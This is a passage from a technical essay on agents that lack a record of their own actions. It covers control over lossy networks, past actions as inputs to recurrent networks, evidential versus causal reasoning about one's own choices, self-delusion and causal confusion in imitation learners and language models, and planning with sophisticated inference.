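Here $a_t^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, through $\bar P$. The expected cost is no longer a quadratic function of the command, so the best command is no longer a fixed multiple of the estimated position. Schenato and colleagues show this with a similar one-dimensional example. The last command is still a fixed multiple of the estimate, because the agent won't need to estimate anything afterwards, but the command before it isn't. An engineer can't design the estimator and the controller separately in this case, and the best controller is generally too complicated to write down.

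In one exception, which resembles the mazes, the sensors report the whole state without noise, and the best command is again a fixed multiple of the estimate. Schenato and colleagues explain that the controller can then deduce whether its command arrived. The separation principle still fails because the network may lose the sensor reading, and the controller's uncertainty then depends on the command it sent.

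The missing acknowledgements can also make control impossible. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% at every step when nobody controls it. With acknowledgements, the best controller can keep it bounded if more than about 17% of the commands and 17% of the sensor readings arrive. Without them, and with noise-free sensors, the condition that Schenato and colleagues derive requires about 30% of each if both links are equally reliable. The difference is smaller on better networks. In their simulation of a two-link robot arm balancing upright, acknowledgements improved control, but the researchers consider the two kinds of network comparable when losses are moderate.

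Later work extends these results. Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola (2019), in *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss*, prove that controllers perform worse without acknowledgements when commands travel over several independent channels. Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola, in *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements*, show that the best control rule becomes nonlinear even when only some acknowledgements are lost.

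An action-unaware agent knows even less than a controller without acknowledgements, because it doesn't remember which commands it sent. The separation principle fails here because the amount of uncertainty depends on the command, as it does in the two rooms. The principle still holds under ordinary motor noise, even though that also leaves the agent unsure exactly what its body did.

### Past actions as inputs to neural networks

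Many agents that learn by trial and error have no explicit model of how their actions change the world. They use a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal state and updates it with each new input. Researchers can test how much a record of past actions helps by running such a network with and without it.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, did this with five Atari video games. One network received only the images on the screen. Another received each image together with the action that preceded it. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the normal games and on a flickering version, in which each image had a 50% chance of being completely black. These are the average scores over 50 games:

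| Game | Normal, images only | Normal, with actions | Flickering, images only | Flickering, with actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.3 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Chopper Command | 1,790 | 1,648 | 1,090 | 1,608 |
| Asteroids | 984 | 1,025 | 871 | 1,040 |
| Double Dunk | −12.8 | −15.2 | −14.4 | −13.0 |
| Frostbite | 2,412 | 2,291 | 674 | 2,003 |

In the normal games, including past actions made little difference, and the network without them scored higher in three of the five. In the flickering games, the network with past actions scored higher in all five. Its lead was large in Frostbite, but in Asteroids and Double Dunk it was small compared with how much the scores varied between plays of the same game. Repeated plays by the same trained network also don't show how much the results would vary if it were retrained.

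Zhu and colleagues discuss a good objection to their approach. If an agent follows a fixed, deterministic rule and remembers all its observations, it can work out its past actions by reapplying the rule, so a separate record of them would be redundant. They reply that a network in training receives only a limited stretch of its history (ten steps in their experiments) and usually can't reconstruct its actions from that. During training, the agent also picks some actions at random and keeps changing its rule, so applying its current rule to old observations may give the wrong actions.

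How much a record of past actions helps also depends on what the agent has to remember. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, used two versions of a T-maze. In the simple version, a signal at the start tells the agent whether the goal is to the north or the south, which the agent has to remember until it reaches the end of a corridor. Networks with and without past actions did about equally well, and the most consistent results came from a network without them. The agent's actions along the way don't change what the signal means, so it only has to remember the signal.

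In the other version, the agent faces a particular direction and has to turn and move forward. It sees the signal for the goal only when it faces the right wall, so it has to know which way it is facing to interpret what it sees. The networks without past actions could not learn this task. Many networks with past actions also failed to learn it within the 300,000 training steps, depending on how they used the actions.

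A network can use an action by adding something to its internal state. Let $x_t$ contain the new observation and the previous internal state. The new internal state is then

$$z_t = \tanh(W x_t + U_{a_{t-1}})$$

where $U_{a_{t-1}}$ is a list of numbers that depends only on the last action. Alternatively, the action can select which weights the network applies to everything else:

$$z_t = \tanh(W_{a_{t-1}} x_t)$$

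Only these multiplicative networks did well when the agent had to keep track of its direction, probably because the effect of a turn depends on where the agent was facing before. A right turn changes north to east, but east to south. The Bayes filter similarly uses a separate table of transition probabilities for each action. But a multiplicative network needs a separate set of weights for every action, and Schlegel and colleagues estimate that a typical Atari network would need 38 million parameters instead of 2 million.

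Another test used a simulated moon lander that could not sense its rotation speed and could measure its tilt only crudely. The multiplicative network again learned fastest. The network without actions seemed to do worst, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the network that added the action. A record of its past actions may therefore be of little use to an agent that cannot combine it properly with what it already believes.

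Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, searched for the best design for each of six sets of benchmark tasks. The best design used past actions in three sets, including one in which simulated robots could sense only their positions or only their velocities. It left them out in the other three, two of which involved robots with unknown physical properties, such as density and friction. This is surprising, because it seems hard to infer friction from a robot's movement without knowing how hard its motors pushed. Perhaps the network could reconstruct its actions, as in the objection that Zhu and colleagues discuss. But Ni and colleagues varied several design choices at once, so comparing their best designs doesn't isolate the effect of including actions.

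One experiment isolated the effect of past rewards in a task where a walking robot could not sense its velocity. Adding past rewards to its observations and actions raised its score from 982 to 1,345, probably because the rewards helped reveal how fast it was moving. An agent can sometimes get missing information from another source, including information about its past actions. Extra inputs also have drawbacks. For example, past actions can mislead a network that learns by imitation.

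### When the loss is small and when it is large

Better sensors make the record less valuable. Suppose the two-room agent starts with probability 0.8 for room L, switches or stays with equal probability, takes one sensor reading, and then has to guess where it is. It guesses correctly with these probabilities:

| Accuracy of the sensor | With a record of the action | Without a record |
|---|---|---|
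| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A sensor with an accuracy of 0.50 is useless, so the agent depends entirely on its record. With an accuracy of 0.90, the agent should always guess the room its sensor reports, whatever it did before. The record would still make its confidence more accurate, which could matter if a wrong guess had very bad consequences.

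It also matters how different the effects of the possible actions are. If two actions do almost the same thing, the agent loses little by confusing them. If they do very different things, even a poor sensor can tell them apart. The loss is greatest in between, as the cart shows when the agent doesn't know whether its command arrived. The position sensor again has a noise variance of 5. In this table, the agent considers both possibilities and weighs each by how well it fits the reading:

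| Command, in metres | Variance before the reading | Average variance after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 21 | 3.30 |
| 20 | 69 | 2.55 |

With an acknowledgement, the variance would be 5 before the reading and 2.50 after it in every row. A command of 20 metres makes the agent very uncertain at first, but one reading usually shows whether the cart moved. The simpler filter that Schenato and colleagues use combines the two possibilities into a single bell curve and would still have a variance of 4.66 after the reading.

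Keeping the possibilities separate becomes harder over time because every command without an acknowledgement doubles the number of possible histories. After ten such commands, there are 1,024. An action-unaware agent has the same difficulty with its candidate sequences.

To know where it is now, though, an agent mainly needs to know which actions it has taken since its last clear observation. Suppose the cart moves 5 metres forward or backward at random, ten times in a row, without any sensor readings. The variance grows from 4 to 14 if the agent has a record of its moves and to 264 if it doesn't. A single position reading then reduces these to about 3.7 and at most 4.9, so the record no longer matters much. In the mazes, the agents got a perfect reading after every move, so they never had to infer their location from a series of unseen actions. If they had seen their tile only at the start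 and end of each episode, the action-unaware agents would have had much more trouble working out what they had done.

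## When an action tells the agent something it did not know

A record of past actions helps an agent because actions change the world, but an action can also carry information about the world as it was before the agent acted. The interventional and evidential views differ on whether the agent should update on that information. When the two-room agent chooses "switch" near the magnetic field, conditioning on the choice raises its probability for room L from 0.80 to 0.89, while treating the choice as an intervention leaves it at 0.80. The right number depends on how much the agent already knew about why it switched.

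### A test for when a choice is evidence

Let $I$ stand for everything the choice depended on, apart from private randomness. It includes the agent's observations, memories, goals and program, and any disturbance that reached its controller. Private randomness, $r$, is like a coin that the agent tosses for itself. Once $I$ is fixed, the coin has nothing to do with the hidden state. The choice is a function of the two, $a = f(I, r)$, so for a given $I$ every action is equally likely in every hidden state:

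$$P(a\mid s, I) = P(a\mid I)$$

Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(s\mid I, a) = \frac{P(a\mid s, I)}{P(a\mid I)}\,P(s\mid I) = P(s\mid I)$$

An agent that knows $I$ therefore learns nothing about the present state from its own choice. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it both leave the belief at $P(s\mid I)$.

A standard POMDP agent passes this test because it computes each action from its own history. The agent near the magnetic field may not. Suppose the field works by sending a disturbance to the controller, with probability 0.8 in room L and 0.2 in room R. The controller chooses "switch" with probability 0.7 after a disturbance and 0.2 without one. Overall, it switches with probability 0.6 in L and 0.3 in R, as before. The agent's probability for being in L now depends on whether it can sense the disturbance:

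| What the agent senses | Before choosing | After choosing "switch" | After choosing "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a disturbance | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| that there is no disturbance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| nothing, because it has no way to sense disturbances | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

In the first two rows, the agent learns from the disturbance or its absence, and the choice adds no information. In the last row, the choice is the agent's only evidence of the disturbance, so treating it as an intervention would discard that evidence.

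The agent doesn't have to know all of $I$. If its choice also depended on the temperature of its motor, and the temperature had nothing to do with the room, it wouldn't need to know the temperature. It doesn't have to know the hidden state either. Ortega and colleagues point out that conditioning and intervening agree once the agent observes the hidden cause itself, and that observations are often rich enough to reveal it. The test requires less. In the second row of the table, it is enough that the agent knows what moved it, even though it has no idea which room it is in.

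### When the agent has the wrong model of its choice

The derivation assumes that $P(a\mid s, I)$ describes the agent that is choosing. This assumption fails if the agent learned the probability by watching someone better informed, as in the example of the prize and the frog. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a model learns from the trades of someone who knows whether a price is about to rise or fall, but has to guess when it trades by itself.

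The trader's $I$ included the coming price change, but the model's does not. The model's guess depended only on information it already had and on chance, so the model should not update its beliefs on that guess. The interventional view gives the right answer here.

### When the agent cannot see or remember what moved it

Sometimes the agent has the right model of its choice but doesn't know everything the choice depended on. The undetected disturbance is one such case, and forgetting is another. Someone who finds an umbrella in their bag on a sunny afternoon can infer that the morning's forecast was bad, even if they have forgotten reading it.

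Suppose the two-room agent starts with probability 0.5 for each room. Its sensor is right with probability 0.75, and it follows the rule "switch after reading 'L', stay after reading 'R'". It reads "L" and switches. Later it loses the reading and the belief based on it, but keeps a record of the switch. From the record and the rule, it can infer that the reading was "L", so the probability that it was in L before the switch is 0.75. If it treated the switch as an intervention, it would assign that a probability of 0.5.

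The agent still had the reading when it chose, so it learned nothing from its choice. The action became evidence only after the agent forgot why it had taken it. This is a point in favour of the causal agent that Everitt and colleagues define, which counts its past actions as evidence but not the one it is about to take. That combination suits an agent that knows its reasons when it acts and later forgets them, though it looks odd in one with a perfect memory.

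### Predictors and copies

According to Everitt and colleagues, a decision resembles Newcomb's problem if $P(s\mid a)$ differs from $P(s)$ for some state $s$ that the action doesn't affect. A predictor can create this link. It has to study things that exist before the choice, such as the agent's program or habits, and it succeeds because those things also shape the choice. They are therefore part of $I$. If the agent knew all of them, it could predict itself as well as the predictor can, so before choosing it would know what the predictor had probably put in the box.

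The same holds for copies, and for the psychological twins in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both twins are of the same type, which is equally likely to be friendly (cooperates with probability 0.9) or unfriendly (cooperates with probability 0.1). Given their type, the twins choose independently. A twin that doesn't know its type should expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.82 if it cooperates, and 0.18 if it defects. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), an evidential agent expects 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting, so it cooperates.

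Now suppose one twin learns that it is friendly. The other twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the first one does, because their coins are independent. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8 and defecting has one of 2.8, so the evidential agent now defects, as the causal agent does. If the twins shared a coin, one twin's move would still be evidence of the other's.

"Knowing $I$" has to include knowing what follows from it. An agent could have its entire source code and all its inputs and still not know what it will do, because it hasn't finished the computation. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what it knows, so the derivation above does not cover this case. Until an agent has computed its own move, it can learn something about an exact copy's move by supposing that it will itself cooperate.

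### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells used this kind of reasoning to defend evidential decision theory. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the idea with a literal tickle, which you feel in your little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box, and never otherwise. Once you have checked your finger, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes.

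R. A. Fisher's imaginary smoking gene can work in the same way. Suppose the gene influences smoking only through a craving, which 90% of carriers and 50% of other people feel. Suppose also that nearly everyone who feels the craving continues to smoke, while nearly everyone else quits. A smoker starts with a 0.3 chance of carrying the gene. If they notice the craving, the chance rises to 0.44, and quitting won't lower it. An evidential agent who has noticed the craving already has the bad news, so they have no reason to quit to avoid it.

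Most such problems don't mention a tickle. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which he called a *metatickle*. A gene or a character trait can influence a rational agent's choice only by giving it beliefs and desires that make one act look best, so an agent that knows its beliefs and desires would then know everything that matters in $I$. The argument assumes, as *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) spells out, that the agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and that the agent is sufficiently aware of all three, perhaps because it has watched itself deliberate.

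If this is right, the evidential agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and pets the kitten in the parasite example, as the causal agent does. Evidential theorists who think one should take only one box will not want this defence.

### A signal too brief to notice

Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, objects with a story about a cinema. You would like some popcorn, but you are nearly sure it has sold out. The word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn left, but too briefly for anyone to notice consciously. You know you are suggestible, and you are nearly sure you will go for popcorn only if the signal moves you.

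Suppose there is a 2% chance of popcorn, and you would go with probability 95% after a signal and 0.1% without one. If you condition on going, the probability of popcorn rises to 95%, so according to evidential decision theory, you should go. Sobel thinks you should obviously stay in your seat, because the popcorn has almost certainly sold out.

Sobel grants Eells that deliberation would eventually make your choice uninformative, but argues that it could do so too late. You notice that you favour going, take this as a sign that there is popcorn, favour going even more, and end up nearly sure that you will go and that there is popcorn. Your choice then tells you nothing new because you have already drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

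The test shows that this reasoning misapplies the probabilities 0.95 and 0.001, which describe someone who is responding to the signal. If you go because of a calculation, you would have gone with or without a signal, so your going is no evidence of popcorn, and the probability should stay at 2%. But this reply works only if you know that the signal didn't influence your reasoning, and you can't be sure of that if you can't notice the signal. So the tickle defence doesn't cover influences hidden from the agent, and in those cases the evidential and causal theories can still disagree.

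Sobel also notes that even a successful defence would apply only to ideally rational agents. Eells himself thought a decision theory should be usable by less sophisticated agents.

### Getting stuck at one box

Brian Skyrms raised a different objection, which doesn't depend on hidden influences. Huttegger presents it as a model of deliberation in which the agent gradually becomes more inclined towards whichever option currently looks better. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent prefers to take one box as long as doing so makes the million more likely by at least 0.001, because \$1,000 is a thousandth of \$1,000,000. Eells expects this difference in probability to disappear as the agent becomes certain of what it will do.

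Let $x$ be the agent's current probability that it will take both boxes, and suppose that the difference is $3.2\,x(1-x)$. When the agent is undecided ($x = 0.5$), the difference is 0.8, so the agent leans towards one box and $x$ falls. When $x$ reaches about 0.0003, the difference has shrunk to 0.001 and the two options look equally good. Below that, taking both looks better, so $x$ rises again. The agent therefore stays 99.97% sure that it will take one box and never becomes certain. It would become certain of taking both boxes only if it started out more than 99.97% sure that it would.

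Huttegger's solution is to let the difference shrink as the agent deliberates, whether or not the agent is close to certainty, because the agent keeps learning about its own inclinations. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but it starts to lean towards both once the difference falls below 0.001, and from almost any starting point it ends up taking both. Huttegger accepts that the two theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective. His model also assumes that deliberation will uncover everything the choice depends on, and Sobel's cinema story is a reason to doubt that.

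### A padlock with a secret code

In 2024 Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion in a small neural network trained to play a padlock game. The padlock has 15 switches with two positions each, and the player flips one switch per turn until they match a code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, and the last five change from game to game. The network learned from the games of experts who knew the whole code and so never needed more than 15 flips. The training data included the experts' moves but not the code.

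In those games, the lock always opened once the expert had flipped the last necessary switch. When the network played, it could only guess the last five digits, but it predicted that its guesses would work as well as the experts' moves. The researchers compared its predictions of success with the true probabilities, using the measure of distance between distributions that appears in variational free energy. The network scored 1.386, where zero would be perfect. A model that gave success a probability of 1 when the true probability was one in four would get the same score.

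The researchers then trained the network on games it had played itself, labelled with what had happened. Its score fell to 0.177. Unlike the method Ortega and colleagues propose, this method doesn't require an expert who can say what they would have done. But it does require an environment that responds to the network's actions, and a hidden code that is independent of them.

The network opened the lock in 17.1% of games, about as often as before (16.3%), so the extra training corrected its expectations more than its play. A player who sets the first ten switches correctly and then flips each of the other five once will pass through 6 of the 32 possible settings of those five, which gives a 19% chance of success. The expert games were still useful, because a network trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

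This is self-delusion and not just poor learning, because a network that had learned the experts' games perfectly would have made the same mistake. But the researchers designed the game to produce the error, and they left the extension to full-scale language models for later work. They also describe a related error, in which a model treats its action as evidence of how well it will act later.

### Imitators that copy the last action

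Imitation learners can also go wrong when they have a record of past actions, but often for a simpler reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained pairs of neural networks on the same recordings of an expert. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Both networks learned to predict the expert's moves almost perfectly on recordings they had not seen. But when they had to act, the networks with the previous action either needed many more recordings to do as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves better.

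They cite a similar result from simulated driving. Imitators that received a history of the car's positions predicted the expert better than imitators without one, but when they drove, they had about twice as many collisions and needed more than twice as many interventions.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a car at a traffic light. The driver brakes while the light is red and accelerates when it turns green. An imitator that follows the rule "do whatever the driver did last" can predict every moment of this recording except the one when the light changes. But if it drives by this rule, it will never leave the traffic light. Wen and colleagues expect this problem when the expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the imitator can work out the previous action from its observations.

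Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, using imitators that received the last two observations. In all six tasks, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's was. Imitators that were more repetitive than their experts also tended to earn less reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move. As a remedy, they trained the network to discard information about the previous action, except for what it shared with the next one.

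In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, this is not self-delusion. As Kaddour and colleagues explain, the imitator sees everything that the expert based its choices on and only has to find out which parts mattered, so there is no hidden fact that the previous action could reveal. The imitator has learned a rule that works only while someone else is driving, but it has not formed a false belief about the road. It would do better without the information about the previous action.

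The robots of Wen and colleagues are harder to classify because their imitators saw only part of the state. A driver might brake for a cyclist whom the camera can't see. If the driver has just braked, there is probably a cyclist, and the car should go on braking. An imitator that draws the same inference from its own accidental braking is under a delusion, because that braking is not evidence of a cyclist. Its behavior looks the same as a copycat's, since both go on braking. A researcher could tell them apart by checking whether the imitator predicts that a cyclist will come into view. Another test is to let the imitator see what the driver saw, which would cure the delusion but might not stop a copycat from repeating its last action.

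Researchers were still working on causal confusion in 2025. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) teaches an imitator which parts of an image matter by using records of where human experts looked. Both methods are meant for an imitator that attends to the wrong thing, and they wouldn't help one that lacks information the expert had.

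### Language models and their own mistakes

A language model's earlier answers are past actions, and they usually stay in its context, the text on which it bases its next answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested what happens when those answers contain mistakes. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but they made more mistakes as the task went on.

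The growing length of the text alone could have caused this. To test that, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, so a model wasn't penalised for carrying an old error forward. The model was less accurate when the history contained more errors. Very large models without step-by-step reasoning were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes.

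The model has all the words and numbers it needs for this task, so nothing about the task is hidden. But it may treat its earlier answers as evidence about the kind of writer it is imitating. Suppose 90% of writers are careful and get 1% of their answers wrong, while the rest are careless and get half wrong. Before seeing any answers, a good predictor expects an error with probability 0.06. After one wrong answer, it expects another with probability 0.43. This is correct as a prediction about an unknown writer, but if the model samples its own answers from it, the model will make errors at the predicted rates.

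This would be a form of self-delusion in which the hidden state is the writer's competence. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the models as drifting towards a personality that makes errors. But the models may simply be continuing whatever pattern they find in the text, which would also fit the results. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Because the researchers planted the errors, it also doesn't show whether a model reacts differently to its own mistakes than to the same mistakes from someone else.

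The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task and not just likely text. Their earlier reasoning was also removed from the context, so they approached each turn afresh, without referring back to their old answers in their new reasoning. Asking the other models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The researchers also found the effect in more realistic tests of AI agents, but they stress that their results describe the models of the time and not a permanent property of the technology.

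A clearer case of self-delusion in a language model would involve a fact the model doesn't know. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses the author of a research paper and then believes its own guess, like the fast-food assistant that guessed the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect such errors to be small when the conversation reveals the relevant facts, and large when it doesn't and the model can't find out more. They also warn that a model later trained on its own text will only confirm its own delusions. The padlock network learned from its own games without this problem, because the record of each game included whether the lock had opened.

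## How assumptions about future actions change the value of a plan

The value of an action often depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Buying a map wastes money if the buyer never looks at it. An agent that compares plans must therefore make assumptions about its later choices. A wrong assumption can make the comparison wrong even if the agent has a complete record of its past actions and an accurate belief about the present.

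### Two doors and a cue

A prize worth 1 is behind one of two equally likely doors, and the agent may open only one. It can first listen for a cue that indicates the right door 90% of the time, but listening subtracts 0.1 from its reward.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| open left now | 0.5 |
| listen, then open left | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| listen, then follow the cue | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The first two plans are action sequences, and the third is a policy, a rule that makes the second action depend on what the agent hears. An agent that considers only sequences opens a door at once, because listening seems only to lower the plan's value by 0.1.

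The two kinds of planner average and maximize in a different order. Let $o$ be the cue and $V(a,o)$ the value of opening door $a$ after hearing it:

$$\text{sequence:}\quad \max_a \sum_o P(o)\,V(a,o) \qquad\qquad \text{policy:}\quad \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a V(a,o)$$

The policy planner never assigns listening a lower value than the sequence planner does. The sequence planner picks a door using its present belief, which is 0.5 for each door. The policy planner picks a door for each belief it might have after listening, which will be 0.9 for one door and 0.1 for the other. Planning to listen doesn't change its present belief about the doors, since its possible later beliefs average out to 0.5 for each door.

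The same problem arises when a random event occurs between two actions. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe a goal with two routes that share a first step. After that step, the agent lands at random in one of two places, each of which requires a different second step. Any plan that fixes both steps in advance fails if the agent lands in the place that requires the other second step. The shared first step therefore looks bad, although an agent that took it and then chose its second step based on where it landed would do well.

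Replanning after every observation only partly solves this. The sequence planner would follow the cue if it heard it, but it chooses its first action by comparing sequences, so it never listens.

### Sophisticated inference

Most active inference agents compare action sequences. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, instead let the agent predict how its beliefs will change and what it will then do. They take the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes having beliefs about one's own or someone else's beliefs. For each action it considers, the agent does the following:

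1. It predicts which observations could follow and how likely each one is.
2. It works out the belief it would hold after each observation.
3. It scores the actions it could take from that belief, and uses the scores to predict its choice.
4. It averages these later scores over the observations and choices, and adds the average to the score of the first action.

It can repeat this for as many steps as it wants to look ahead. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) writes out the calculation. If $g(b,a)$ is the expected free energy of the next step alone and $b_o$ is the belief the agent would hold after observing $o$, it amounts to

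$$G(b,a) = g(b,a) + \sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\sum_{a'} Q(a'\mid b_o)\,G(b_o,a'), \qquad Q(a'\mid b_o) = \sigma\big(-G(b_o,a')\big)$$

The factor $Q(a'\mid b_o)$ is a small self-model that predicts the agent's next choice from the belief the agent will have when it chooses.

*Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) relates this recursion to dynamic programming, a standard method that works backwards from the last step. The recursion saves the agent from listing every possible policy. With four actions, two possible observations after each action and three steps, there are 64 action sequences and 16,384 policies, but the recursion has to score fewer than 300 actions. The number of actions to score still grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so Friston and colleagues have the agent skip paths it considers improbable.

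Their main example resembles the two doors. A slot machine has left and right arms, one of which increases your winnings while the other reduces them, and a centre arm that tells you which is which. Once you have pulled the left or right arm, you can't switch to the other. Friston and colleagues argue that the game confounds an agent that only maximizes expected payoff, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. But a policy of pulling the centre arm and then acting on what it reveals has a higher expected payoff than any fixed sequence. An agent that cares only about winning should therefore choose that policy, just as the agent at the two doors should pay for the cue. The paper points out that one branch of reinforcement learning already plans over future beliefs, and that sophisticated inference reproduces it when the agent's choices stop being random. The remaining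 difference is the quantity the agent optimizes.

### Rewarding information directly

Expected free energy gives a plan credit for the information it will provide, whether or not the agent will use it. The cue is worth 0.37 units of information, measured with natural logarithms. Suppose a prize of 1 counts as much as one unit of information. We can leave out what the agent learns by opening a door, since it has no choices left by then. The plans then have these scores, and lower is better:

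| Plan | $G$ | $G$ if the prize and the cost count four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| open left now | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| listen, then open left | −0.77 | −1.97 |
| listen, then follow the cue | −1.17 | −3.57 |

In the first column, even an agent that compares only the two sequences decides to listen, because the credit for information makes up for its failure to foresee its own reaction to the cue. After it hears the cue, it makes a new plan and follows it. In the second column, the cue is worth more to the same agent, but it opens a door at once because the credit for information is still 0.37 while everything else has quadrupled.

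The agent may also seek useless information. Suppose that for the same 0.1 it could look at a coin that has landed under a cup. The coin has nothing to do with the prize, but seeing it provides 0.69 units of information. "Look at the coin, then open left" therefore has a $G$ of −1.09, and the sequence planner prefers it to listening. An agent that compares policies still narrowly prefers the cue, but it would choose to look at two coins instead if it could see both for the same 0.1.

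Friston and colleagues consider it a strength that their agents seek more information than a task requires, because this accounts for curiosity. Curiosity is useful to an agent that doesn't yet know which facts it will need, but it is a poor substitute for predicting how the agent will use a fact. Cooper (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, treats expected free energy as a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs. On this reading, curiosity is part of the agent's reward, while the recursion is part of how it predicts its future, so a designer could use either without the other.

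Nuijten and colleagues tested how far curiosity can compensate. Their Reactivity Maze has five ordinary places, two of which could be the goal. A cue reveals which one is, but leaving the cue puts the agent in one of the five places at random. The agent's moves always work when a knob is fully up, but when the knob is lower, a move may drop the agent into a safe place that it can't leave. At the end, the agent gets 0.33 if it is in the safe place. If the knob is fully up, it gets 1 for being at the goal and −1 for being at any other ordinary place.

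A fixed sequence that visits the cue and then makes a set move, with the knob fully up, ends at the goal only one time in five. Its average reward is −0.6. An agent that looks where it has landed before it moves can get 1 every time. Over 200 episodes, three methods that give credit for information had these results:

| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
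| Action sequences scored by expected free energy | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| The method of Nuijten and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The sequence planner replanned at every step, so it could use the cue once it had seen it. It lost reward mainly because it often didn't visit the cue. In a T-maze where every move had a fixed effect, all three methods visited the cue and found the prize in every episode. Curiosity and replanning were enough in that maze because the planner didn't also have to anticipate how it would react to chance outcomes.

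Two other methods, which gave no credit for information, never visited the cue in either maze. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that an agent without such credit can't anticipate the value of the cue. This is true of the kinds of plan they tested, in which later actions could depend at most on the agent's location, not on what it had read at the cue. The two-door agent can calculate that listening is worth 0.8 without credit for information, because one of its plans is to follow the cue.

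### Mispredicting one's later choices

Suppose that after listening, the agent will follow the cue with probability $r$ and otherwise open the left door regardless. Then

$$V(\text{listen}) = r \times 0.9 + (1-r)\times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4 + 0.4\,r$$

The sequence planner in effect assumes that $r$ is 0, whereas the best policy makes $r$ equal to 1. Listening is worthwhile if $r$ is above 0.25. An agent that listens because it expects to follow the cue, but then forgets to, gets 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. If it wrongly expects to ignore the cue, it gets 0.5 instead of 0.8. In this game, underestimating one's chance of following the cue is therefore worse than overestimating it, but a large enough penalty for listening would reverse that.

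Sophisticated agents can also undervalue a plan. The recursion predicts the next choice with $\sigma(-G)$, which gives some probability to poor actions even if the agent will take the best one. This example leaves out the credit for information. After the cue indicates the left door, opening left is worth 0.9 and opening right is worth 0.1, so the agent predicts that it will follow the cue with probability 0.69. It therefore values listening at 0.55. If the cue were right only 80% of the time, the agent would value listening at 0.49 and open a door at once, although listening and then following the cue would be worth 0.7.

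A designer can fix this by multiplying $G$ by a large number before applying $\sigma$, so that the agent predicts it will almost always take the better action. But the prediction has to match how the agent will actually choose, so if the agent does choose at random with the original probabilities, the lower value was correct.

### Plans conditioned on success

Another family of methods turns planning around. The agent supposes that things will go well, and infers which actions would lead to that. This approach is known as control as inference. Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference*, explain that it requires a "belief in optimality". The designer adds an imaginary event, success, which is more probable when the cost is low. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ and the temperature $\lambda$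 sets how much differences in reward matter, then

$$P(\text{success}\mid s,a) \propto e^{\,r(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The agent then treats success as something it has observed and conditions on it. This lets engineers plan with the algorithms they already use to estimate hidden states. Watson and colleagues, for example, treat the target a machine should reach as a measurement and use smoothing to infer the motor inputs that would explain it.

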